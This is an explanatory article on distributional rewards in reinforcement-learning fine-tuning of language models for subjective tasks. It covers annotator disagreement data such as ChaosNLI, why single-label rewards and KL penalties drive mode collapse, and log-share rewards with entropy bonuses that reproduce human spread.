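# Distributional rewards for subjective judgements in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

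## Subjective judgements, labels and rewards

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its initial training. The model produces answers, a rule or a second model gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a sum or a programming exercise, the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Other tasks have no single agreed answer. Two careful people can report different feelings about the same picture, or disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. A distributional reward is meant for these tasks. It scores the model against the spread of people's answers, or against a set of acceptable answers, rather than against a single answer as an ordinary reward does.

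In *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) define subjective language as text whose interpretation depends on personal perspectives, feelings or opinions. Their survey covers tasks including sentiment, emotion, sarcasm and humour. They note that such tasks often lack a single ground truth, so the people who label the data disagree.

### From votes to labels

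Those people are annotators, who choose a category for each item. Usually several annotators label each item, and the makers of the dataset keep the category with the most votes. *Robust Image Emotion Classification via Multi-Level Affective Captioning* (2025) describes a typical case, a collection of 1,269 pictures from Twitter. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, marked each picture as positive or negative, and the category with at least three votes became the label. The result is a hard label, a single category treated as the only correct answer.

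Voting can also decide which items enter a dataset. *Building a Large Scale Dataset for Image Emotion Recognition* (2016) gathered pictures from Flickr and Instagram by searching for eight emotion words, then asked five workers per picture a yes-or-no question, such as whether they felt anger on seeing it. The dataset keeps only the 23,308 pictures on which at least three workers agreed, according to *Emotional Semantics-Preserved and Feature-Aligned CycleGAN for Visual Emotion Adaptation* (2020). Candidate workers first took a test that required them to pick one of the eight emotions for each picture, which proved difficult, particularly because they could choose only one.

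Suppose a large group of people look at a picture of a hot-air balloon high above a canyon, and 60% of them call the feeling joy, 30% awe and 10% fear. These shares are the picture's annotator distribution. If $n_c$ of $N$ annotators choose category $c$, its share is $p_c = n_c/N$. A majority vote over the whole group gives the hard label "joy".

The label does not record the other 40%. A picture of a birthday party that 98% of people call joy gets the same label as the balloon, so a model trained only on labels cannot learn that people disagree much more about the balloon. It also cannot learn that awe is a common reading of the balloon, that fear is a rarer one, and that nobody reads it as disgust, because all three answers are marked equally wrong.

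With few annotators, the label also depends partly on chance. If five people drawn at random from the large group label the balloon, a majority chooses joy about 68% of the time. About 16% of the time a majority chooses awe, which would then be recorded as the correct answer. A majority chooses fear about 1% of the time, and in the remaining 15% of cases no category gets a majority.

### ChaosNLI: a hundred opinions per item

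The same problem occurs in natural language inference (NLI), a task that seems to depend more on logic than feeling. Annotators read a context and a statement, then decide whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The development sets of two standard English datasets, SNLI and MNLI, have five labels for each item, and researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

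In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items on which only three of the five original labels had agreed. They also collected 100 labels for each of the 1,532 development items of αNLI, a related task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for an event. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 464,500 judgements.

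The new majority label differed from the old one in 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose items with weak agreement. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one, but these figures are minimums because nobody relabelled the other items.

Two items show that a three-to-two vote can reflect quite different situations. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the hundred new ones chose neutral, so the small panel's majority was a minority view and more votes corrected it. In the other, a person glides with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the statement describes the person as "falling to safety". The original vote was again three to two for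 entailment, but the hundred new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, so collecting more votes would not produce a meaningful hard label.

Some of the spread could come from carelessness, so Nie and colleagues screened their annotators. They began with an entry test of five easy items and excluded anyone who made a single mistake, which removed about 40% of the NLI candidates. They also mixed easy items into the real work and blocked anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75%. A repeat of the measurement is more convincing than the screening. A separate group of annotators gave another 100 labels to each of 200 randomly sampled items, and the two groups' distributions nearly coincided. The average distance between them was 0.06 on the SNLI items and 0.07 on the MNLI items, where 0 means identical, while the best language models of the time stayed above 0.2. The proportions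 are therefore stable enough to measure, whether people disagree because of vague wording, different experience or something else.

Supervised learning used such proportions before reinforcement learning did. An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for every category at once, so a training program can compare its output directly with the annotator distribution, which is then called a soft label. *Seeking Subjectivity in Visual Emotion Distribution Learning* (2022) did this for pictures, using viewers' votes as the target. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two small text classifiers to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of annotators who chose a label. On most of their test sets, these classifiers came closer to the annotators than much larger prompted language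 models did.

Reinforcement learning methods have mostly kept using hard labels. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that methods for ambiguous labels developed mainly within conventional supervised learning. In *DSPO*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that existing reinforcement-learning methods for emotions in pictures still reward a match with one discrete label. Part of the reason is that a language model in reinforcement learning is rewarded for the text it produces, and a single word such as "awe" contains no distribution to score.

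### Policy, rollout, reward and advantage

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Seen this way it is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ and prompt $x$. One response drawn from the policy during training is a rollout. A reward function turns the rollout into a number, and training changes the model's parameters so as to raise the average reward over prompts and rollouts. With a hard label $y^*$ the usual choice is

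$$R(y, y^*) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ matches } y^*, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A raw reward is hard to interpret alone. A score of 1 on a question that the model always gets right teaches it nothing, while the same score on a hard question is informative. Training algorithms therefore compare the reward with what the model would normally earn on that prompt, and the difference is the advantage. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the normal reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average as the yardstick:

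$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Some versions don't divide by std. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also clips the size of each update and adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

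Suppose the balloon picture has the hard label "joy" and a group of four rollouts gives the answers joy, joy, awe and fear. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.5 for each joy and −0.5 for awe and for fear. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, gives final advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Awe gets the same advantage as fear, although three people in ten would choose awe, and disgust in place of either would also have got −1.

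Suppose the next group is joy, joy, joy, awe. The mean is now 0.75, so each joy gets +0.25 and awe gets −0.75 before the division. The standard deviation is 0.433, so the division gives +0.58 and −1.73. The awe answer is penalised more than before, although the answer itself has not changed. This is an example of a general bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail.

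If all four rollouts answer joy, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator. *OR Else* (2026) notes that programs also differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would change the first group's advantages from ±1 to ±0.87. These details have little effect on the direction of an update, but they change its size, and papers do not always specify them.

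### Measuring spread and distance

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

It is zero when one category has all the probability, and largest when all categories are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The balloon's annotator distribution has an entropy of 1.30 bits, out of a possible 1.58 for three categories. (Much training code uses natural logarithms, which multiply each figure by 0.69 and make the balloon's entropy 0.90.)

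Entropy does not depend on which category has which share. If a model answers joy 60% of the time, awe 10% and fear 30%, its entropy is also 1.30 bits, even though the shares of awe and fear are swapped. Comparing the model with people requires a measure that takes two distributions, $P$ for the people and $Q$ for the model.

Total variation distance is the simplest:

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

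The total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and runs from 0 to 1. For a model that always answers joy, the differences on the balloon picture are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Half their sum is 0.4, which is the combined share of people who answered awe or fear, the answers the model never gives.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios:

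$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. With the people's distribution first, the divergence is infinite for the always-joy model, because that model gives zero probability to answers that people choose. With the model's distribution first, it is 0.74 bits, because only the joy category contributes to the sum.

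Jensen-Shannon divergence removes both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. The literature abbreviates both to JSD. Nie and colleagues use the abbreviation for the distance, while *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which still uses ChaosNLI as a test, uses it for the divergence. A divergence of 0.04 corresponds to a distance of 0.2, so comparing one model's divergence with another's distance can make one of two equally good models look five times better.

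Here are three models' distributions for the balloon picture, each against the human 60/30/10:

| Model's answers (joy/awe/fear) | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | KL, people first (bits) | JS divergence | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 33/33/33 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 60/10/30 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The always-joy model ranks last under all the distances. Under total variation, the model that swaps awe and fear ranks above the one that spreads its answers evenly, but under KL divergence it ranks narrowly below, so choosing a measure involves deciding which errors matter more.

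A model's accuracy on hard labels is not a very good guide to how closely its probabilities match the distribution of annotators' labels. Of the models that Nie and colleagues tested on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-large matched the new majority label most often, 64% of the time. But its probabilities were slightly further from the annotators' distribution than a uniform guess was, with a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.311 against 0.302.

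### What the reward scores

A language model can express a range of opinion in several ways. When asked how people would react to the balloon picture, it can write "joy 60%, awe 30%, fear 10%" in a single response, which is a stated distribution. When it is asked for one emotion a hundred times, the frequencies of its answers form its sampled distribution. It can also list several candidates in one response, such as "joy, awe, fear", which is an answer set.

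The form of the model's answer determines what a reward can be computed from. A stated distribution fits in one rollout, so a program can directly measure its distance from the annotator distribution. An answer set also fits in one rollout, but it omits the proportions. "Joy, awe, fear" would be the same list whether people were split 34/33/33 or much less evenly. A rollout that names one emotion is a single draw from the sampled distribution, so it takes a group of such rollouts to show how often the model gives each answer.

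A model that can state a distribution accurately may still fail to sample from it. Suppose the target distribution over three emotions is 60/30/10, with joy at 60%. If a model states these probabilities exactly but answers joy whenever it has to name one emotion, its total variation distance from the target is 0 when stating and 0.4 when sampled. Real models behave similarly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Over 200 calls, the frequencies were 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. Across five such tasks, the average total variation distance was 0.52 for sampling, and 0.03 when the model wrote out the probabilities or a list of example draws.

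The 0.03 is a modest result, because the tasks specify the proportions and the model has little to do beyond repeating them. A second experiment tested knowledge that the prompt did not supply. On 100 questions from American opinion polls, GPT-4o's stated distributions were on average 0.22 away from the real results. When it answered each question in the role of 100 different people with realistic demographic profiles, the pooled answers were 0.46 away. Drawing the profiles from the actual respondents did not help.

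Ni and colleagues found the same ordering on hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot answers. In over 90% of 120 paired comparisons, stated distributions matched the annotators more closely than sampled ones did, but sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. Their design somewhat favours this result because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that can identify the majority label and follows that instruction should give the same answer every time.

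The gap between stated and sampled distributions can also run the other way. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human behaviour in economic games and personality surveys, using the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart numerical answers are. On first moves in the games, with choices rescaled to 0–100, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 8.9 away from people when it stated the distribution and 26.7 away when its answers were sampled. For Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, the figures were 32.3 and 16.9. Over all nine distributional tasks, Centaur ranked second-best when sampled and last when stating the distribution. So stated and sampled distributions depend on training in different ways, and a stated distribution is not simply a more accurate readout of what the model would do if sampled.

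Asking a model for several answers at once can produce much more variety than sampling it repeatedly, with little gain in correctness. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give one medical diagnosis per case, then compared two ways of getting three diagnoses from it. Three separate samples had a diversity score of 0.62, where 1 means that all the answers are distinct. A single request for three diagnoses raised the score to 0.99, with no further training. The share of correct diagnoses in the set rose only from 0.62 to 0.67, and the accuracy of the answer treated as the model's first choice fell from 0.50 to 0.42.

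## Why a single-label reward produces a single answer

When the reward is based on a single label, a model that reproduces the distribution of annotators' answers receives less expected reward than a model that always gives their most common answer. This holds for any training algorithm because it follows from how expected reward is calculated.

As before, $p_c$ is the annotators' share for category $c$ and $q_c$ is the policy's. Suppose the balloon picture always has the label "joy". A rollout then gets a reward of 1 if it answers joy and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is $q_{\text{joy}}$. A policy that always answers joy has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.60 for a policy that copies the 60/30/10 split.

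An obvious repair is to drop the majority vote and draw a fresh label from the annotators each time the picture comes up in training. Joy is then the correct answer 60% of the time, awe 30% and fear 10%, and the expected reward becomes

$$E[R] = \sum_c q_c \, p_c$$

Matching the annotators' label frequencies now gives an expected reward of $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$, while always answering joy gives 0.60. The fresh labels carry full information about the spread, but the best policy is still to always answer joy.

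The sum is linear in the policy, because each $q_c$ is multiplied by a fixed number. Moving one percentage point of probability from awe to joy adds 0.003 to the expected reward, however much has already moved, so the expected reward keeps rising until awe has no probability left. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, without an additional term, maximising expected reward leads to a response with the highest reward with probability one. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, the model gives the first every time. Maximising expected reward leaves the proportions undetermined only when responses tie exactly for the highest reward.

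The same fresh labels would work in supervised learning, which usually scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label. The average score is $\sum_c p_c \log q_c$, which is highest when the model's probabilities $q_c$ match the annotators' label frequencies $p_c$. A model that always answers joy scores minus infinity as soon as a label is awe. The problem therefore comes from the 0-or-1 reward for a single named answer, even when the labels are good.

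### How training moves towards one answer

The linearity argument identifies the best policy, but training could in principle stop well short of it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the path. They treat the model as a softmax over a few outcomes (each outcome has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of the score) and follow the gradient of expected reward in small, exact steps. The ratio between two answers then changes at the rate

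$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i a_i - q_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, here without division by the standard deviation.

Training moves the policy away from the annotators' distribution even if the two match perfectly at the start. With a fresh label for each rollout, the average reward is then 0.46, so the advantages are +0.14 for joy, −0.16 for awe and −0.36 for fear. Multiplied by the probabilities (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), they become +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036. Joy therefore gains on both alternatives, and as its probability rises, its advantage is multiplied by a larger number.

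Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse happens even among equally good answers, because the likelier one gets the larger update. This mechanism operates when a worse answer is also possible, since the two equally good answers then both have positive advantages. If every possible answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the policy would drift only through sampling noise. Sampling can also make a model settle on the wrong answer. If a policy answers "joy" only 5% of the time, 81% of groups of four rollouts contain no "joy", so nothing in those groups can reinforce it.

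If all rollouts in a group share one freshly drawn label, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. For large groups, the update follows the gradient of $\sum_c p_c \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{q_c}$ instead of the expected reward. For the balloon, always answering joy still scores higher (1.88) than copying the annotators (1.48). But if people split evenly among three emotions, spreading answers evenly scores 1.23, while always giving any one answer scores 1.05. The division can therefore preserve variety in the answers on very divided items, but it does not make the policy match the annotators in general.

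### Does a KL penalty prevent the collapse?

Most training setups, GRPO included, maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the one that training started from:

$$\sum_c q_c \, r_c - \beta \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{q^{\text{ref}}_c}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference, weighted by $\beta$. It makes the objective nonlinear, so the argument above no longer applies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) lists avoiding mode collapse (concentration on one or a few answers) as a corollary of the penalty. If the reference gives every answer some probability, so does the best policy.

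*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that policy in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to $q_c$, and set the result to zero:

$$r_c - \beta\left(\log \frac{q_c}{q^{\text{ref}}_c} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $q_c$ gives

$$q_c \propto q^{\text{ref}}_c \, \exp(r_c / \beta)$$

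The corollary is correct, since an exponential is never zero. But "above zero" is a weak guarantee. Suppose the reference is uniform over the three emotions and labels are fresh draws, so that the expected rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The optimum for several values of $\beta$ is:

| $\beta$ | Joy | Awe | Fear | Total variation distance from 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.40 |
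| 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.35 |
| 0.18 | 0.799 | 0.151 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.601 | 0.255 | 0.144 | 0.04 |
| 0.43 | 0.552 | 0.275 | 0.173 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.426 | 0.316 | 0.258 | 0.17 |

No value gives exactly 0.6/0.3/0.1. For joy to be twice as likely as awe, $0.3/\beta$ must equal $\log 2$, so $\beta$ must be about 0.43. For awe to be three times as likely as fear, $0.2/\beta$ must equal $\log 3$, which requires about 0.18. (Logarithms in this section are natural.)

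A $\beta$ of 0.35 comes close on this picture but fails on others. Suppose 98% of people label the birthday party "joy" and the rest split evenly between "awe" and "fear". With $\beta = 0.35$, the model would answer something other than "joy" 11% of the time. Lowering that to 2% would take a $\beta$ of about 0.21. One setting for a whole dataset can therefore leave the model too varied on some items and too uniform on others. Values in common use are also much lower than 0.35. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

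Training concentrates probability on one answer even when the reference already matches the annotators perfectly. With fresh labels and $\beta = 0.1$, a 60/30/10 split across joy, awe and fear becomes 97.5/2.4/0.1. With the fixed label "joy", awe and fear both receive zero reward, so they keep their 3:1 ratio, but their combined share falls from 40% to 0.003%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training with the penalty is equivalent to moving the policy towards the distribution in the formula. Under common settings that distribution is concentrated, so a successful run produces a concentrated policy. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, so if the reference rarely gives a good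 answer, lowering $\beta$ does not make it more likely relative to an equally rewarded one.

If a reward accepts several answers equally, a very small $\beta$ should in theory preserve the reference model's proportions among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, though it can easily represent a policy that always gives one accepted answer. When $\beta$ is small, the gain in validity outweighs the loss of variety, so training tends towards that policy. This is a qualitative prediction, and the paper does not estimate how often it happens.

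In experiments, the KL penalty's effect on diversity and accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with six values of the penalty weight $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.3. On a planning task called PantryPlan, the starting model had a diversity score of 0.91, and the model trained with the strongest penalty scored 0.93. At least one of its eight attempts was correct 83% of the time, slightly better than with the paper's own method, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a task called MathIR, the same penalty cut that success rate to 21%, compared with 82% for rehearsal, and the diversity score was still only 0.10. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. If the base model was reasonably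 capable, the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. The variety that the penalty can preserve is the reference model's, which may not resemble the variety in people's answers.

### A reward that does reproduce the spread

The formula for the optimum also suggests a solution. If the exponential of the reward is to come out as the annotator share, the reward should be the logarithm of that share. Set $r_c = \log p_c$, replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one, and the objective becomes

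$$\sum_c q_c \log p_c - \sum_c q_c \log q_c = -KL(q \,\|\, p)$$

The objective's maximum is zero, and the policy reaches it only when $q$ equals $p$. For the balloon, the rewards are −0.51 for joy, −1.20 for awe and −2.30 for fear. Always answering joy scores −0.51, because that policy has no entropy to add to the reward. Giving the three answers equally often scores −0.24, swapping the annotators' probabilities for awe and fear scores −0.22, and matching the annotators' distribution scores 0.

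The log reward and the entropy term are both necessary. With the log reward alone, the objective is linear again and always answering joy is best. The entropy weight $\alpha$ also matters, because the optimal policy is $q_c \propto p_c^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the model answers joy 99.9% of the time, and at $\alpha = 2$ its answers flatten to a 47/33/19 split. An emotion that no annotator chose gets a reward of minus infinity, which is too harsh when there are only five annotators, so an implementation needs to set a minimum share for each emotion.

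### Preference matching RLHF and its successors

Xiao and colleagues derived this entropy term in a different way in 2024, while studying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores $r$ such that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. These scores already act as log-probabilities, up to a constant. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, coffee's score is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than tea's.

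They then asked which additional term $R(\pi)$ would make the best policy reproduce these preferences, with each response's probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{r_i}$. The condition for a maximum is

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0$$

If the policy matches the preferences, $r_i$ equals $\log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more gives the equation $\pi R'' + 2R' + 1/\pi = 0$, whose solution is

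$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants don't affect the optimum, and the average of $-\log \pi$ is the entropy. So among terms that depend only on a response's probability under the policy, the entropy bonus with weight one is essentially the only one that works. The standard KL penalty mixes in the reference model's probabilities. If people split 70/30 in favor of coffee and the reference model splits 90/10, the trained model with $\beta = 1$ answers "coffee" 95% of the time.

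Xiao and colleagues found that the method produced nonsense when applied directly to open-ended text. Perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token, rose to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. One sample repeated the word "thank" over and over. They suggest this probably happened because the vast majority of possible token sequences are meaningless, and an entropy bonus over all sequences rewards the model for giving them probability. A task with a handful of emotion labels mostly avoids this problem, as long as the bonus covers only the labels and not the wording around them.

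Their revised version gives the entropy bonus only to responses that are sufficiently likely under the reference model, and applies the KL penalty to the rest. They used KL divergence to compare each trained model's preferences between pairs of responses with the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The OPT result comes from a setting that multiplies the learned rewards by ten, which also makes the target preferences more extreme. With unscaled rewards, the best improvement was from 1.17 to 0.89. These numbers measure agreement with a reward model, not with people directly. The revised models matched these preferences better but had lower entropy than the ordinary RLHF models, so their responses were less varied overall.

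Slocum and colleagues built on the same idea with Soft Preference Learning. They point out that the KL penalty both rewards entropy and keeps the model near the reference, and they weight these two effects separately. When a fraction $p$ of people prefer a response, ordinary RLHF gives that response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \, p^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral reference, an 80/20 preference becomes probabilities of 99.9999% and 0.0001%. An entropy weight of one removes the exponent on $p$. In their chat experiments, however, weights between the standard setting and one gave the best results, because quality dropped when the entropy weight was high.

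Other methods change the reward so that the optimum is a different distribution. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, by GX-Chen and colleagues, raises the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, until all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. If joy and awe both count as good, each gets 50%, whatever proportions people chose. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the answer's frequency in the group. Once the policy matches the balloon's 60/30/10 split, the expected rewards are 0.6/0.6, 0.3/0.3 and 0.1/0.1, all equal to 1, so training no longer favours any answer. On a two-dimensional grid task with a known target, this cut the distance from the target from 0.028 under GRPO to 0.003, but in four dimensions the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Another approach trains policies in a game where they compete to produce the preferred response.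 According to *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), such games can yield mixed answers, but they can hardly be made to match a chosen distribution exactly.

### Do models trained on verifiable rewards miss disagreement?

If rewarding single correct answers affects models beyond the training tasks, it might also make them worse at predicting how people disagree. Ni and colleagues tested this in a study presented in 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, which also includes their comparison of stated and sampled distributions. They compared RLHF models with models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks an answer to a maths problem or runs a piece of code. The study covered 60 prompting settings and models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Its five datasets, three of which concern emotion, contain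 only yes-or-no questions, so a single share $p$ describes the annotators' answers to each one.

The first of their three measures, variance correlation, is how closely the model's variance, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, tracks the annotators' variance across items. This correlation can be perfect even when the predicted shares are wrong. For example, a model that predicts 0.1 and 0.2 when the annotators' shares are 0.4 and 0.5 still ranks the two items correctly. The second measure is therefore the average gap between $p$ and $\hat p$, which for yes-or-no questions is the total variation distance. The third, F1, measures how well the model identifies the majority label.

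The clearest result was on items where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, where the RLVR models' stated distributions were closer to the annotators' in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agree, the RLVR models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons but the better variance correlation in only 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Making the RLVR models reason for longer rarely helped.

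On the divided items, RLVR models prompted without worked examples did worse on average than RLHF models that reasoned step by step, on all five datasets. They did better on four of the five than RLHF models that answered without reasoning, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's RLVR and RLHF models disagreed. In 85% of them, the RLVR model assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guideline in the same way, while the RLHF model considered people's different backgrounds.

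This fits the idea that single-answer rewards discourage attention to disagreement, but comparing finished models cannot isolate the cause. The RLVR models come from the DeepSeek-R1 series, and most are distilled, meaning that they learned from text written by the largest model and did not go through its reinforcement learning. They therefore differ from their RLHF counterparts in training data as well as in reward. Their training also centred on maths and code, so nobody had rewarded them for majority labels on hate speech or emotion. In addition, the linearity argument is about the answers a model gives when sampled, while the 18% figure is about the proportions it states. A cleaner test is to train the same starting model on the same data with different rewards. Wu and colleagues do this by comparing SHALA-LLM with a majority-label baseline, and MaD-RL has been compared with a correctness-only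 version in the same way.

### When a hard label is the right target

For many questions, training should push the model to one answer. If 30% of people make a mistake in a long multiplication, a model should not learn to make the same mistake 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit their goal to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference.

A linear reward is an advantage when an item has a right answer. As long as that answer is the item's most common label, a model earns the most reward by always giving it, however many of the other labels are wrong. Slocum and colleagues make a related point about their chat data, on which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably largely because of random error. In that case, giving extra weight to the majority filters out the noise, as a vote would.

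Training with noisy labels gives this some support. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted a share of the labels in seven combinations of model and subject. With up to 30% corrupted, test performance stayed close to the clean-label result in most combinations. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with as much as 70% corrupted, but Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, deteriorated at 50%. A corrupted item in this setup has no majority of correct labels to offset the wrong one. Memorisation is part of the danger, and Llama learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones.

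*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view. It also identifies a flaw that could make such experiments overstate how well training tolerates noise. Researchers often generate "wrong" labels with a weaker model, and some of these turn out to be right, so the paper rechecks them before using them. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much noise a hard-label reward tolerates. Subjective data adds a further problem, because a rare label can be either an error or a real disagreement.

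Some uses need a single decision even when people disagree. A photo app that files every picture under one mood should put the balloon under joy, which suits 60% of people. Choosing moods at random in the annotators' proportions would suit only 46%. Ni and colleagues tested models on this kind of task by sampling answers and scoring them against the majority label. RLVR models beat their RLHF counterparts in 62.5% of comparisons.

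But the most common answer does not always lead to the best decision, because some mistakes do more harm than others. An app that hides frightening pictures from small children might reasonably hide anything that one person in ten finds frightening. That rule would hide the balloon, but an app that relied on a model trained to always answer "joy" would show it.

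## Which distribution should the model be trained towards?

The log reward derived above trains the model to reproduce whatever proportions are in the target distribution. If two of five annotators click the wrong button, the model learns to give the wrong answer 40% of the time. So the designer has to decide which disagreements belong in the target, and then estimate the proportions, often from a handful of votes.

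### Error, ambiguity and real differences

People can disagree because someone made a mistake, because the item supports more than one reading, or because they value or perceive things differently. These causes also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of disagreement, notes that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

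Mistakes should stay out of the target distribution, but it can be hard to tell what counts as one. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from natural language inference. The context says that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the context gives a price of 5 or 6 cents. The same annotator later reviewed that reasoning and rejected it, but two colleagues found it sensible. Whether the contradiction label is an error therefore depends on whose judgement is used.

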